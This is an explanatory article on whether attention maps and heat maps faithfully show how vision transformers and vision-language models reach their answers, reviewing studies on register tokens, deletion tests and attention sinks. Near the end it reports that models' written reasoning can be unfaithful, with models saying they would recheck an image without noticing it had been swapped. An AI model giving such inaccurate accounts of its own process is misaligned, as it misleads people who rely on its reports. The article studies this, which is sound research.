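Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained whole networks to make predictions similar to the original network's, but with attention weights as different as possible. They found such networks, but the weights were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace found for individual texts. To compare the original and adversarial weights, they gave both to a simpler model that processes each word without its context. The table shows that model's F1-scores.

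| Weights given to the simpler model | Diabetes | Anaemia | Review sentences | Full reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversarial network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simpler model on every task, and the adversarial weights matched them only for anaemia. This is good evidence that attention weights are not arbitrary, but weaker evidence that they are faithful to the original network, because the test measures how useful they are to a different model. A high weight on "waste" would help almost any model recognise a bad review, whether or not the original network relied on that word.

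The disagreement partly depends on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, which *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (Kurek, Trejter and colleagues, 2025) lists among the assumptions behind the concept of faithfulness. Under this assumption, two networks with the same predictions but different attention would show that attention does not reveal the reasoning. But the adversarial network may simply solve the task differently if the assumption is false. The assumption seems too strong, since a classifier that relies on mouths and one that relies on tags would agree on 95 per cent of the smile classifier's training photos.

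According to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), both sides relied mainly on experiments, and later work suggests that the answer depends heavily on the task. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, conclude that attention maps are useful for forming hypotheses, which researchers must then test by intervening on the model. Others have asked why attention needs to be faithful. *Order in the Court* cites an argument that researchers who want to know which inputs matter could use saliency methods, which exist for that purpose.

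### What carries over to images

All of these experiments used text models, most of them recurrent with only one or two attention layers, so their correlations and flip rates don't apply directly to a vision transformer with 144 heads.

The same arithmetic applies to vision transformers as to text models, because every attention head multiplies weights by values. Different weights can also give nearly the same output, since a vision transformer combines many patches into a few class scores. Mixing information between positions may weaken the link between attention and influence more in images than in text. Jain and Wallace found that attention weights agreed most closely with measures of influence when words had not exchanged information before the attention layer, and a vision transformer's patches exchange information in every layer.

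One objection in the reply was that the network in the news task hardly needed its attention weights to vary. This objection is weaker for images. In a standard vision transformer, information from the patches can reach the classification token only through attention, so the attention blocks as a whole must matter. An individual head may still be unnecessary, and its map will look no different from that of a necessary head.

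### Bright spots in empty background

Attention maps of vision transformers often show a few very bright patches on, for example, a plain wall or clear sky, a further problem that the text debate did not cover. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) traced these artefacts in DINOv2 to tokens with an unusually large norm (vector length).

In the largest DINOv2 model, most patch tokens had a norm below 100, but 2.37 per cent were outliers with a norm above 150, roughly ten times that of ordinary tokens. These outliers emerged around layer 15 of 40, after about a third of training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes. They appeared mostly at patches that closely resembled their neighbours, where the model could discard local detail without losing much information.

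Darcet and colleagues tested what these outlier tokens contain by training linear classifiers on them. A classifier could recover a patch's position from 41.7 per cent of ordinary tokens but only 22.8 per cent of outliers. Another, which had to name the type of aircraft in a photo from one randomly chosen token, was right 17.1 per cent of the time with ordinary tokens and 79.1 per cent with outliers. The outliers had lost much of their local information and gained information about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues conclude that the model reuses uninformative patches as storage.

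A bright spot on the wall behind the unsmiling man may therefore correctly show where the classification token attends, but it doesn't establish that the wall influenced the output, since the token at that position may contain information about the tag or the face.

The researchers fix this by adding a few learned tokens, called registers, to the input. These don't represent any part of the image, and they give the model somewhere else to store global information. One register was enough to remove the visible artefacts, but the researchers used four. DINOv2's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 84.3 to 84.8 per cent. With DINOv2, a method that finds objects without labels improved from 35.3 to 55.4 per cent on one dataset, but it did slightly worse with OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP.

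### The neurons that produce the artefacts

Retraining a large model to add registers takes a lot of compute. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to add them to an existing model. In a 12-layer OpenCLIP model, the outliers appeared after the MLP block of layer 6, and fewer than ten neurons there were consistently very active at the outliers' positions.

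To test whether these "register neurons" cause the artefacts, the researchers copied each neuron's highest activation to a randomly chosen patch and set it to zero everywhere else. The large norm and the classification token's attention both moved to the chosen patch. Changing random neurons had little effect. The researchers could also arrange the bright spots in the shape of a heart by choosing several patches.

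They then moved the outliers out of the image patches by adding one blank token and activating the register neurons there. The attention maps became as clean as those of a model trained with registers, and OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 71.3 per cent. Setting the neurons to zero without giving the outliers a new location reduced performance by about 20 per cent, so the model needs the outliers, but not at any particular patch.

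This strongly suggests that the bright spots are a poor guide to where the evidence is in the image, because their position can change while accuracy stays the same. There is also reason to be cautious about the cleaner maps, because the classification token now directs much of its attention to the added token, which belongs to no patch and doesn't appear in the map. The map looks better partly because it leaves out this token, from which the model reads global information.

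In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) confirmed many of the original findings but showed that attention artefacts and high-norm tokens are not always the same. Maps of attention and token norms were nearly identical in the largest DINOv2 model, but in DINOv2-L, the next smaller version they tested, a patch could dominate the attention map without having an unusual norm. They illustrate this with four images, so it is unclear how often it happens.

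They also found high-norm tokens in models with fewer than 300 million weights. OpenCLIP-B had at least as many as the much larger OpenCLIP-H, while the small DINOv2-S had none. Transformers that process images at several resolutions also behaved differently. In one, Swin-S, high-norm tokens were better than ordinary tokens for reconstructing a patch's pixels, whereas in DINOv2 they were worse.

Some of these comparisons need care, because Baxevanakis and colleagues define outliers as the 2 per cent of tokens with the largest norms in each model. Even a model without artefacts therefore has outliers. For developers, checking norms may not catch every misleading bright spot, and removing high-norm tokens may not clean every map.

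### Deletion and insertion tests

The deletion scores that researchers use to compare heat maps measure the area under a curve, which tracks the model's confidence as the software removes the highest-scoring regions first:

deletion = ∫₀¹ P(c | image without its top fraction f) df

where P is the probability of class c. A lower score is better.

Suppose the smile classifier starts with a confidence of 0.9 in "smiling", and the software removes a quarter of the portrait at a time. If the map ranks the tag highest, the confidence might go from 0.9 to 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The area under the straight lines joining these points is 0.25. If the map ranks the tag lowest, the confidence might go from 0.9 to 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1, for an area of 0.75.

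Insertion measures the same kind of curve while the software restores regions to an empty image, so a higher score is better. Both tests have the same weakness as the grey box over the copyright tag. The model may react to the masking itself, an effect researchers call missingness bias.

Transformers allow a more direct kind of removal because they can process a sequence of any length. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, leave out one of the 196 patch tokens at a time and measure the change in confidence:

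influence of token k = confidence with all tokens − confidence without token k

The result is also a 14 × 14 map, but each value comes from an intervention, so the map takes 196 extra runs per image. Kang and colleagues argue that leaving tokens out keeps the input within the range the model can process naturally. This seems right when one token is removed. It is less certain for a deletion test that leaves only ten tokens, because a model trained on complete images has rarely processed so few.

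To detect shortcuts, Kang and colleagues compare the influence of tokens inside a box around the object with that of tokens outside it. Suppose the box around the man's mouth contains 16 tokens with an influence of 0.01 each, and the only influential token outside it is the tag, at 0.30. The ratio of the largest influence outside the box to the largest inside is 0.30 / 0.01 = 30, which clearly exposes the tag. The ratio of the averages is only about 0.17, because the other 179 tokens outside the box have no influence. They therefore report both ratios. Like other tests that remove one part at a time, this one cannot detect redundant evidence.

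### Results on breast scans

In September 2026, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* compared heat maps for a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. On 116 test scans, how the software removed patches strongly affected the results. When it painted patches black, deleting them in random order scored 0.355 and the best method scored 0.346, so the test hardly distinguished good maps from random ones. When it stopped the transformer from attending to the removed patches, random order scored 0.512 and the best method scored 0.336.

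The table shows results with this second kind of removal. Gradient rollout combines rollout with the gradients for a class. Because the attention maps are not class-specific, the researchers also averaged the gradient-based maps over all three classes.

| Heat map | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.512 | 0.505 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.407 | 0.562 |
| Rollout | 0.413 | 0.565 |
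| Grad-CAM for one class | 0.336 | 0.637 |
| Gradient rollout for one class | 0.336 | 0.621 |
| Grad-CAM averaged over classes | 0.475 | 0.528 |
| Gradient rollout averaged over classes | 0.409 | 0.537 |

Both attention maps did better than random but worse than the two best class-specific methods. Their disadvantage almost disappeared against maps averaged over classes, none of which beat last-layer attention by more than 0.01 on either test. Much of the benefit of gradients therefore seems to come from information about the class. The comparison may be slightly unfair to Grad-CAM, because averaging over classes can blur a map that was accurate for one of them.

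The classifier classified only 57 per cent of the scans correctly, so these rankings may not hold for stronger models. The paper also cites an earlier medical study in which attention-based maps scored well on quantitative tests and radiologists found them useful.

### Results on industrial inspection

Attention maps succeeded more clearly in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (May 2026). The researchers trained four networks to recognise defect patterns on wafer maps, grids that mark the faulty chips on a silicon wafer. They used rollout for ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, and Grad-CAM for two convolutional networks and Swin-Tiny, a transformer that keeps its features in a spatial grid.

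Rollout had a deletion score of 0.211, compared with 0.432 to 0.525 for the networks with Grad-CAM. It also had the highest insertion score, and the lowest deletion score for eight of the nine classes. Rollout scored better even though the vision transformer's accuracy averaged 80 per cent over the classes, compared with 90 per cent for the convolutional networks.

The researchers suggest that an explanation works best when it is computed from the operations the network uses to pass information to its output. However, each score reflects both a network and an explanation method, so the comparison doesn't show that rollout is better than Grad-CAM on the same model. When the researchers applied RISE, the random-masking method, all four networks scored between 0.091 and 0.130. Rollout had therefore missed much of what the deletion test could detect, although rollout needs one run of the network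 and RISE needed 4,000.

Rollout's lead also depended on how the software removed pixels. Setting them to zero makes sense for wafer maps because zero already represents the background. When the software blurred the pixels instead, rollout's deletion score worsened to 0.693, and a convolutional network with Grad-CAM did best, at 0.559. The researchers think blurring penalises maps that pick out small regions, because a small cluster of faulty chips stays visible enough for the network to recognise.

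The study also measured stability by comparing the heat maps before and after slightly rotating or shifting each wafer map, or adding noise to it. Grad-CAM on one of the convolutional networks had the highest median stability, about 0.99 out of 1, but the worst deletion score. Its maps were stable because they highlighted much the same area for most wafers, regardless of where the defects were.

One method for making vision transformers "faithful" adds noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model before classification. Experiments by Kurek and colleagues broadly confirmed that this makes heat maps more robust to adversarial changes but uses much more energy. They also object that the method's definition of faithfulness covers only stability.

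The industrial study repeated its tests on MVTec AD, a set of photos of products such as carpets and metal nuts with the defects outlined. Rollout had the worst deletion score of the four pairings, at 0.770, compared with 0.413 to 0.671 for Grad-CAM. Yet its maps overlapped best with the real defects, with an IoU of 0.244 compared with 0.102 to 0.141 for Grad-CAM. An inspector who chose the maps that best matched the visible damage would have picked the pairing with the worst deletion score. How the researchers removed pixels may also have affected the deletion ranking, and they trained each network only once on these photos.

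## Attention maps as evidence of how vision-language models reason

Suppose a developer gives a vision-language model the portrait of the unsmiling man and asks whether the man is smiling. The model answers "no", and the attention map for that word is bright at the mouth. The developer might conclude that the model read information from the mouth region, that its answer depended on the mouth, or that it interpreted the mouth correctly.

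These claims need different tests. An attention map is direct evidence only about reading, because its weights are the proportions in which a head mixes tokens. To test dependence, the developer has to change the mouth and see whether the answer changes. To test interpretation, the developer needs images on which the model can't get the right answer another way, such as from what it has learned about typical portraits.

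### Where the model reads from

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, compared attention with regions that people had marked as the evidence for an answer. They used AUC, where 0.5 is chance, to measure how well attention weights separated evidence patches from other patches. Early layers mostly attended to the question, while later ones concentrated on small parts of the image. Averaging attention over all layers gave AUCs between 0.57 and 0.76 for six models. Their method, which uses only the layers that did best on a small annotated sample and removes isolated bright patches, gave 0.79 to 0.85. A map from well-chosen layers can therefore be a fairly good guide to the marked evidence.

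Attention maps did much worse in *AnswerMap* (2026), which had the model Qwen3-VL-4B point to an object described in words, then checked whether attention was high at that point. The AUC, here the chance that the map ranks the chosen place above a random one, was only 0.38 for the best of the model's 36 layers, below the 0.5 expected by chance. The larger Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.63.

The paper attributes the low score to attention sinks, tokens that receive a lot of attention but are irrelevant to the text. When the smaller model pointed to different places, the centre of its attention hardly moved. Liu and colleagues' filter for isolated bright patches probably removes some of these sinks, which may explain part of the disagreement. The two studies also used different models and images.

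Sinks outside the image can also take up much of a model's attention. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) measured sinks in ten models and found that, in most of those that use full attention in every layer, a single text position received 62 to 77 per cent of the question's attention. Within the image, *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (2026) found that the attention of four models was disproportionately concentrated along the border across 1,800 pairs of images and questions. A copyright tag in the corner of a portrait could therefore look bright in an attention map even if the model never used the tag.

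Large regions also collect more attention because they contain more visual tokens. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) corrects for this by dividing the attention inside and outside an object by the number of tokens in each region. Suppose the mouth covers 16 of 576 tokens and receives 10 per cent of the image's attention. It then averages 0.63 per cent per token, compared with 0.16 per cent elsewhere, so the mouth accounts for 80 per cent of the sum of the two averages. Uniform attention would give 50 per cent. The correction doesn't remove a bias towards borders or sinks, so the developer should also check whether the mouth stays equally bright when the question is about the man's shirt.

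### Whether the answer depends on the bright region

The strongest evidence for attention comes from *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026), which tested a model containing a visual grounder, a component whose attention picks out image regions. The paper masked the regions with the most attention and, as a control, the same number of random regions. On V* Bench, a test of fine-grained visual perception, masking the attended regions reduced accuracy from 83.8 per cent to 36.5 per cent, while masking random regions reduced it only to 77.7 per cent.

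This is good evidence that the grounder finds regions the answers depend on. But the grounder is part of a specially trained system, so the result doesn't show that the attention weights of an ordinary vision-language model are equally informative.

Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (May 2026) tested ordinary attention weights in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* by masking the 30 per cent of image patches that received the most attention. Accuracy fell by 8.2 points for LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 points for PaliGemma. They conclude that attention is causally necessary for extracting visual features. However, they report no control with random patches, so some of the drop could come from losing almost a third of the image, whichever patches were masked. They also report no masking result for Qwen2-VL, the third model in the study.

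The missing control matters because the effect of random masking varies greatly between tasks. Lan and Walter (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, found that removing a substantial share of the image tokens hardly reduced performance on a widely used hallucination benchmark. Liu and colleagues, however, masked a random 30 per cent of patches and tested LLaVA-NeXT-7B on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photos. The model must have scored below 12 per cent without their method, because they report that the method raised accuracy by 25.8 points, a relative gain of over 220 per cent. A drop of 8 or 11 points could therefore be substantial on one benchmark but smaller than the effect of random masking on another.

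*AnswerMap* does include random controls. It divides each image into 64 cells, greys out the eight with the highest map scores, and counts how often a previously correct answer changes. The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-4B on TextVQA and on GQA, which asks about objects and their relations. Occlusion makes its map by greying out one cell at a time. Gradient relevance is the later method of Chefer and colleagues for models that combine images and text.

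| Cells removed | Answers changed, TextVQA (%) | Answers changed, GQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest in AnswerMap | 53.4 | 22.4 |
| Highest by occlusion | 48.8 | 18.2 |
| Highest by gradient relevance | 36.8 | 17.1 |
| Highest attention, best layer | 18.8 | 3.0 |
| Highest by attention rollout | 9.5 | 3.4 |
| Random | 8.2 | 4.5 |

The paper concludes that attention fails this test. That seems right for GQA, where removing the most-attended cells changed fewer answers than removing random ones. On TextVQA, removing the most-attended cells changed more than twice as many answers as removing random ones, so attention provided some information about what the answers depended on, but it missed most of what the other methods found.

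When Wahba and colleagues tested WISH, their method for explaining single words, they also found that the same model's attention can be competitive with other methods on one task and nearly useless on another. They deleted pixels in order, starting with those each method ranked most important, and measured how far the log probability of the target word fell, so a higher score is better. For Qwen3-VL-8B on questions from the VQAv2 dataset, raw attention scored 0.80, WISH scored 0.92, and the five other methods scored between 0.65 and 0.79. When the target was the name of the main object in an ImageNet photo, attention scored only 0.18 and WISH scored 1.03.

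According to *AnswerMap*, Song and colleagues found that faithfulness varies from input to input, and that often no attended region is necessary on its own (*Visual attention faithfulness in vision-language models is heterogeneous*, 2026). Redundant evidence could produce this pattern, for example if two signs in a photo both name the street.

Disabling attention heads provides more direct evidence. In the examples from *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, a model asked to draw a box around a described object put the box in the wrong place when the researchers disabled the 20 heads whose maps had concentrated on the object. These heads therefore seem to matter for locating objects, but the examples can't show how often disabling them causes this error.

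A map can also show evidence for a word the model has not yet written. In a caption about a woman leading a horse, WISH's map for the "a" before "horse" already highlights the horse. Wahba and colleagues call this look-ahead grounding. They test it by masking the region highlighted for an article and measuring how much the log probability of the following noun falls. They then subtract the average fall from masking the regions highlighted for the caption's other articles, so maps that were identical for every word would score zero. If the log probability of "horse" fell by 1.2 when the region for its own article was masked and by 0.5 when the region for the woman's article was masked, the score would be 0.7.

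Wahba and colleagues report evidence for look-ahead grounding in the models they studied. A bright region on the attention map for the word "a" is therefore not necessarily noise, but a developer who reads the map one word at a time could misinterpret the region.

### Correct regions and wrong answers

An answer can be wrong even if it depends on the right region. Liu and colleagues found that later layers gave much more attention to the marked evidence than to the rest of the image, whether the answer was correct or incorrect. They call attending to the evidence but answering incorrectly "seeing but not believing". In one example, a model wrongly connected "Logitech" with "nano receiver", probably because the two terms often occur together in its training text.

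These averages show that well-placed attention is weak evidence that an answer is correct, although the model may not have attended to the evidence before every wrong answer.

Liu and colleagues then used the attention maps to alter the images. Their method, VEA (Visual Evidence Augmentation), first uses about 100 annotated examples to find the 10 per cent of layers whose attention best matches the evidence. For a new image, it averages the attention in those layers. If a patch scores more than ten times as high as all its neighbours, VEA replaces its score with their average. It then blurs the map and darkens the image according to

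new pixel value = (0.5 + 0.5 · e) × old pixel value

where e is the patch's score. A pixel with e = 1 keeps its full brightness, one with e = 0.6 keeps 80 per cent, and one with e = 0 keeps half. The model then answers the question again using the darkened image.

VEA raised the share of exactly correct answers by an average of 5.67 percentage points across eight models and four datasets that require reading text in documents or photos. Average gains ranged from 3.6 points for InternVL3.5-14B to 11.1 points for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which improved from 38.5 to 49.6 per cent.

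LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5, however, used maps from Qwen2.5-VL because of technical problems with extracting attention. LLaVA-NeXT's gain, the largest, therefore shows that one model's attention can help another, not that LLaVA-NeXT had already found the evidence. The four Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3 models, which used attention from their own families, gained 5.5 points on average, so the overall benefit doesn't depend on using maps from another family.

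It is less clear why the highlighting helps. Liu and colleagues argue that the models perceive the evidence but fail to use it. But darkening the background also changes what the vision encoder receives, which could improve perception. None of the four methods they compare with VEA highlights a random region, so the results don't show how much of the benefit depends on highlighting the right place. One of those methods improved exact matches by an average of 3.6 points without changing the image, by having the model extract detailed information from it before answering.

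In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested how vision-language models interpret images that contradict common knowledge. They used an image generator to add a leg to pictures of 91 animals, which gave them 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. They asked five commercial models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, how many legs each animal had.

The models recognised and counted familiar subjects perfectly in a separate set of 66 unaltered images. But on the altered animals, they counted correctly in 1.01 per cent of cases for birds and 2.50 per cent for mammals. Across all seven kinds of altered image, including flags, logos and game boards, accuracy averaged 17.05 per cent, and 75.70 per cent of answers matched the wrong answer that prior knowledge or the surrounding pattern would suggest. Masking the background raised accuracy by 21.09 percentage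 points, so the context seems to have encouraged the familiar answer.

The attention weights of these commercial models are not public, so the results can't show where the models attended. But they illustrate why an attention map highlighting the legs would be ambiguous. A model might attend to a chicken's legs to count them, or to recognise a chicken and then answer "two" from memory. On an ordinary photo, both processes give the right answer and could produce the same map, whereas on the altered photo only counting gives the right answer. The models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better, but the reason for testing with altered images still applies.

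In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues used images that contradict common sense to identify a small set of attention heads that mediate conflicts between the visual input and the model's stored knowledge. Intervening on these heads steered the model's answers, but an attention map averaged over all heads could miss them.

Wrong answers can also depend on a specific region that does not contain the object in question. *AnswerMap* asked Qwen3-VL-4B whether named objects were present in photos. The model answered "yes" 4,006 times, including 223 when the object was absent. Greying out the region that AnswerMap scored highest reversed 69.5 per cent of these false claims, compared with 11.2 per cent for a random region. The model seems to have mistaken something there for the object, so an answer's dependence on a region does not show that the model interpreted the region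 correctly.

### Written reasoning and fading visual input

Many vision-language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which gives a developer text to compare with the attention map. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) identifies two ways this reasoning goes wrong when a model describes differences between images. Sometimes the model barely attends to the region that differs and seems to guess. In other cases, it attends to the correct region but describes it with the wrong attribute. A developer who saw only the map would detect the first problem and miss the second.

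The visual parts of a model's reasoning can also be unfaithful. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) found that in models that reason with both visual information and text, the visual information was less faithful. The paper's training method encourages models to use visual evidence that is sufficient for the answer but contains little else. This made the visual information more faithful, but faithfulness was not consistently related to accuracy. Apparently, a model can answer correctly without relying on the visual evidence it presents, or rely on that evidence and still answer incorrectly.

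Models may also rely less on the image and more on language patterns as they generate more text, according to earlier work cited by Liu and colleagues. Rescaled attention maps can hide this, since the map for the hundredth word may look as bright as the one for the first.

Longer reasoning did not reliably help the models that Vo and colleagues tested. On a subset of their questions, accuracy rose to about 40 per cent as the number of reasoning tokens increased, then declined. The image's influence may fade as reasoning gets longer, but the decline could also occur because harder questions lead to longer reasoning. *AnswerMap* cites a more direct test by Shi and colleagues (2026), in which models wrote that they would check a figure again but rarely noticed that it had been swapped. A model's statement that it is looking at the image again is therefore not evidence that it does so.

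### Attention sharpness and correctness

People often assume that a model's answer is more trustworthy if its attention is concentrated in one place. Mann and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. They averaged the attention over heads and answer tokens in each layer, then rescaled it so that the weights on the image patches summed to 1.

They measured sharpness in two ways. Spatial entropy is

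H = −(sum of m · log m over all patches)

where m is the weight on a patch. It is 0 if one patch has all the weight, 1.39 if four patches share it equally, and 6.36 if it is uniform over 576 patches. The second measure keeps only the patches with the strongest attention and counts the separate clusters they form, minus one. A single bright area scores 0, and three separate areas score 2.

Mann and colleagues tested whether these measures correlated with the correctness of each answer. Their 3,090 items were 1,000 POPE questions about whether an object is present, 2,000 questions about counting and spatial relations, and 90 open-ended questions. The correlation was 0.001 for the number of clusters (95 per cent confidence interval −0.034 to 0.036) and −0.012 for entropy (−0.047 to 0.024), so any linear relationship in the combined data is very weak at most. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*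 (2026), by many of the same researchers, covers the same three models and reports several of the same figures, so it is not independent confirmation.

A near-zero correlation between attention sharpness and correctness could arise because sharp attention helps with some questions and not others. Mann and colleagues examined 100 of LLaVA's wrong answers and found sharp attention on the relevant object in about 15 per cent. Attention was scattered in about 22 per cent of correct answers, mostly for questions about the whole scene, such as whether the day was rainy. But mixing question types doesn't fully explain the result, because sharpness also didn't predict correctness on POPE alone.

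The table compares it with other signals on POPE. Each figure is the chance that a correct answer gets a higher score than an incorrect one. Self-consistency is the share of ten sampled answers that agree with the most common one. The probe is a classifier trained on a layer's activations to predict whether an answer is correct.

| Signal | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention sharpness | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
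| Model's confidence in its answer | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Self-consistency | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |
| Probe on the best layer | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |

The probe had one advantage in this comparison, because it was trained on correct and incorrect answers while the sharpness measures had no training. Mann and colleagues also trained a network on LLaVA's full attention maps from all 32 layers, and it scored 0.725. The maps therefore contain information about correctness that the sharpness measures don't capture, though less than the hidden activations contain.

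How sharply a model's attention is focused is also different from where it is focused. PaliGemma's attention was tightly focused on the dog when it wrongly answered that the dog had no collar, but the study did not systematically measure whether attention fell on the correct evidence. The study's results rule out concentrated attention as a general sign of a correct answer in these models, but they do not rule out every use of attention maps.

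Mann and colleagues suggest that attention maps do not show the later processing of visual information. They applied each model's final output layer to its intermediate activations to see when the correct answer began to score higher than the alternatives. At the layer they identify as the peak of visual integration, MLP blocks accounted for 82.1 per cent of the update in LLaVA, 68.2 per cent in Qwen2-VL and 47.6 per cent in PaliGemma. In one counting example, LLaVA's attention formed three clusters for three baseball players, but the model answered "four" with 92 per cent confidence.

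The neuron experiments are less convincing. Mann and colleagues used a probe to pick the neurons in a late layer that best predicted whether the model's answer was correct, then switched them off. In LLaVA, switching off five of them lowered accuracy on 200 questions from 54.5 to 52.5 per cent, while switching off five random neurons had no effect. On the questions about identifying objects, switching off the five selected neurons lowered accuracy from 100 to 91.7 per cent. Switching off ten selected neurons lowered PaliGemma's accuracy by 0.7 points and did not change Qwen2-VL's. Switching off 1,000 random neurons, about half the layer, lowered PaliGemma's accuracy by only 1 point.

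They conclude that LLaVA concentrates the information in a few late neurons, while the other two models spread it widely. But LLaVA's overall loss is a net change of only four answers. The drop of 8.3 points could mean one answer in 12 or four in 48. The tests of PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL used 100 questions each. Removing a whole MLP block from Qwen2-VL raised its accuracy from 55 to 60 per cent, a change of about the size that chance could produce.

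The paper's results for single neurons are also contradictory. The text reports changes of at most 0.5 points, while a figure caption gives an average drop of 30.1 per cent for nine neurons. The experiments suggest that the three models differ, but they can't establish that architecture causes the difference.

### Alternatives to attention maps

Mann and colleagues recommend probes and self-consistency as signals of reliability. A developer can use either to identify answers that may be unreliable, but neither shows which part of the image produced an answer. Probes also need labelled examples, and their performance varies. For PaliGemma on VQAv2, the model's own confidence predicted correctness better than the probe did, scoring 0.892 against the probe's 0.795.

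WISH produces a heat map based on gradients instead of attention weights. Wahba and colleagues tested it on six models and four datasets, using both deletion and insertion tests. It outperformed the two other recent word-level methods, TAM and DEX-AR, in 40 of 48 comparisons. Its advantage was largest for words in captions that the models had written. When the researchers supplied the name of the main object in an ImageNet photo, DEX-AR did better than WISH on the deletion test for three of the six models.

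AnswerMap avoids the model's internal weights altogether. It cuts the image into, for example, eight horizontal and eight vertical strips. It shows each strip to the model separately and asks whether the thing in question is there. The probability of "yes" becomes the strip's score, and each cell of the map gets

cell score = row score × column score

Suppose the question is about a copyright tag and the image is divided into three rows and three columns. If the rows score 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 and the columns score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8, the bottom right cell scores 0.72 (0.9 × 0.8) and the top left cell scores 0.01 (0.1 × 0.1). An eight-by-eight map needs 16 questions, compared with 65 runs for occlusion. The method works on commercial models that return the probabilities of their answers, and the paper demonstrates it on GPT-6-sol.

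Multiplying row scores by column scores causes errors when there are two objects. With tags in the top left and bottom right corners, the outer rows and columns might all score 0.9. All four corners would then score 0.81, although two of them are empty.

AnswerMap scored an AUC of 0.82 on the pointing test with Qwen3-VL-4B. Replacing the image with a blank one reduced this to exactly 0.5, so the map's location comes from the image and not from the wording of the question. However, the test compares two answers from the same model, so it shows that the model recognises the object where it points, but not that this place determined its answer to another question.

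The deletion test is better evidence that a model's answer depends on the region AnswerMap identifies. On TextVQA, removing that region changed about half of the correct answers in all four models, while removing a random region changed less than 10 per cent. Occlusion came within 1 point of AnswerMap in three of the models, so AnswerMap's main advantage in those models is that it needs less computation.

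AnswerMap also measures something slightly different from what the model used for its original answer, because each strip's score shows whether the model recognises the object in that strip alone. If an answer depends on how two distant objects relate to each other, any single strip may contain too little evidence. This could be one reason removing the highest-scoring cells changed only 22.4 per cent of answers on GQA.

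In the paper's last test, the model receives an enlarged crop of the highest-scoring region along with the original image. On 500 TextVQA questions, adding this crop corrected half of the model's 42 wrong answers. But a random crop corrected 38 per cent of them, and the highest-scoring crop also made some correct answers wrong. Overall accuracy rose only from 91.6 to 92.4 per cent, a net gain of four answers.
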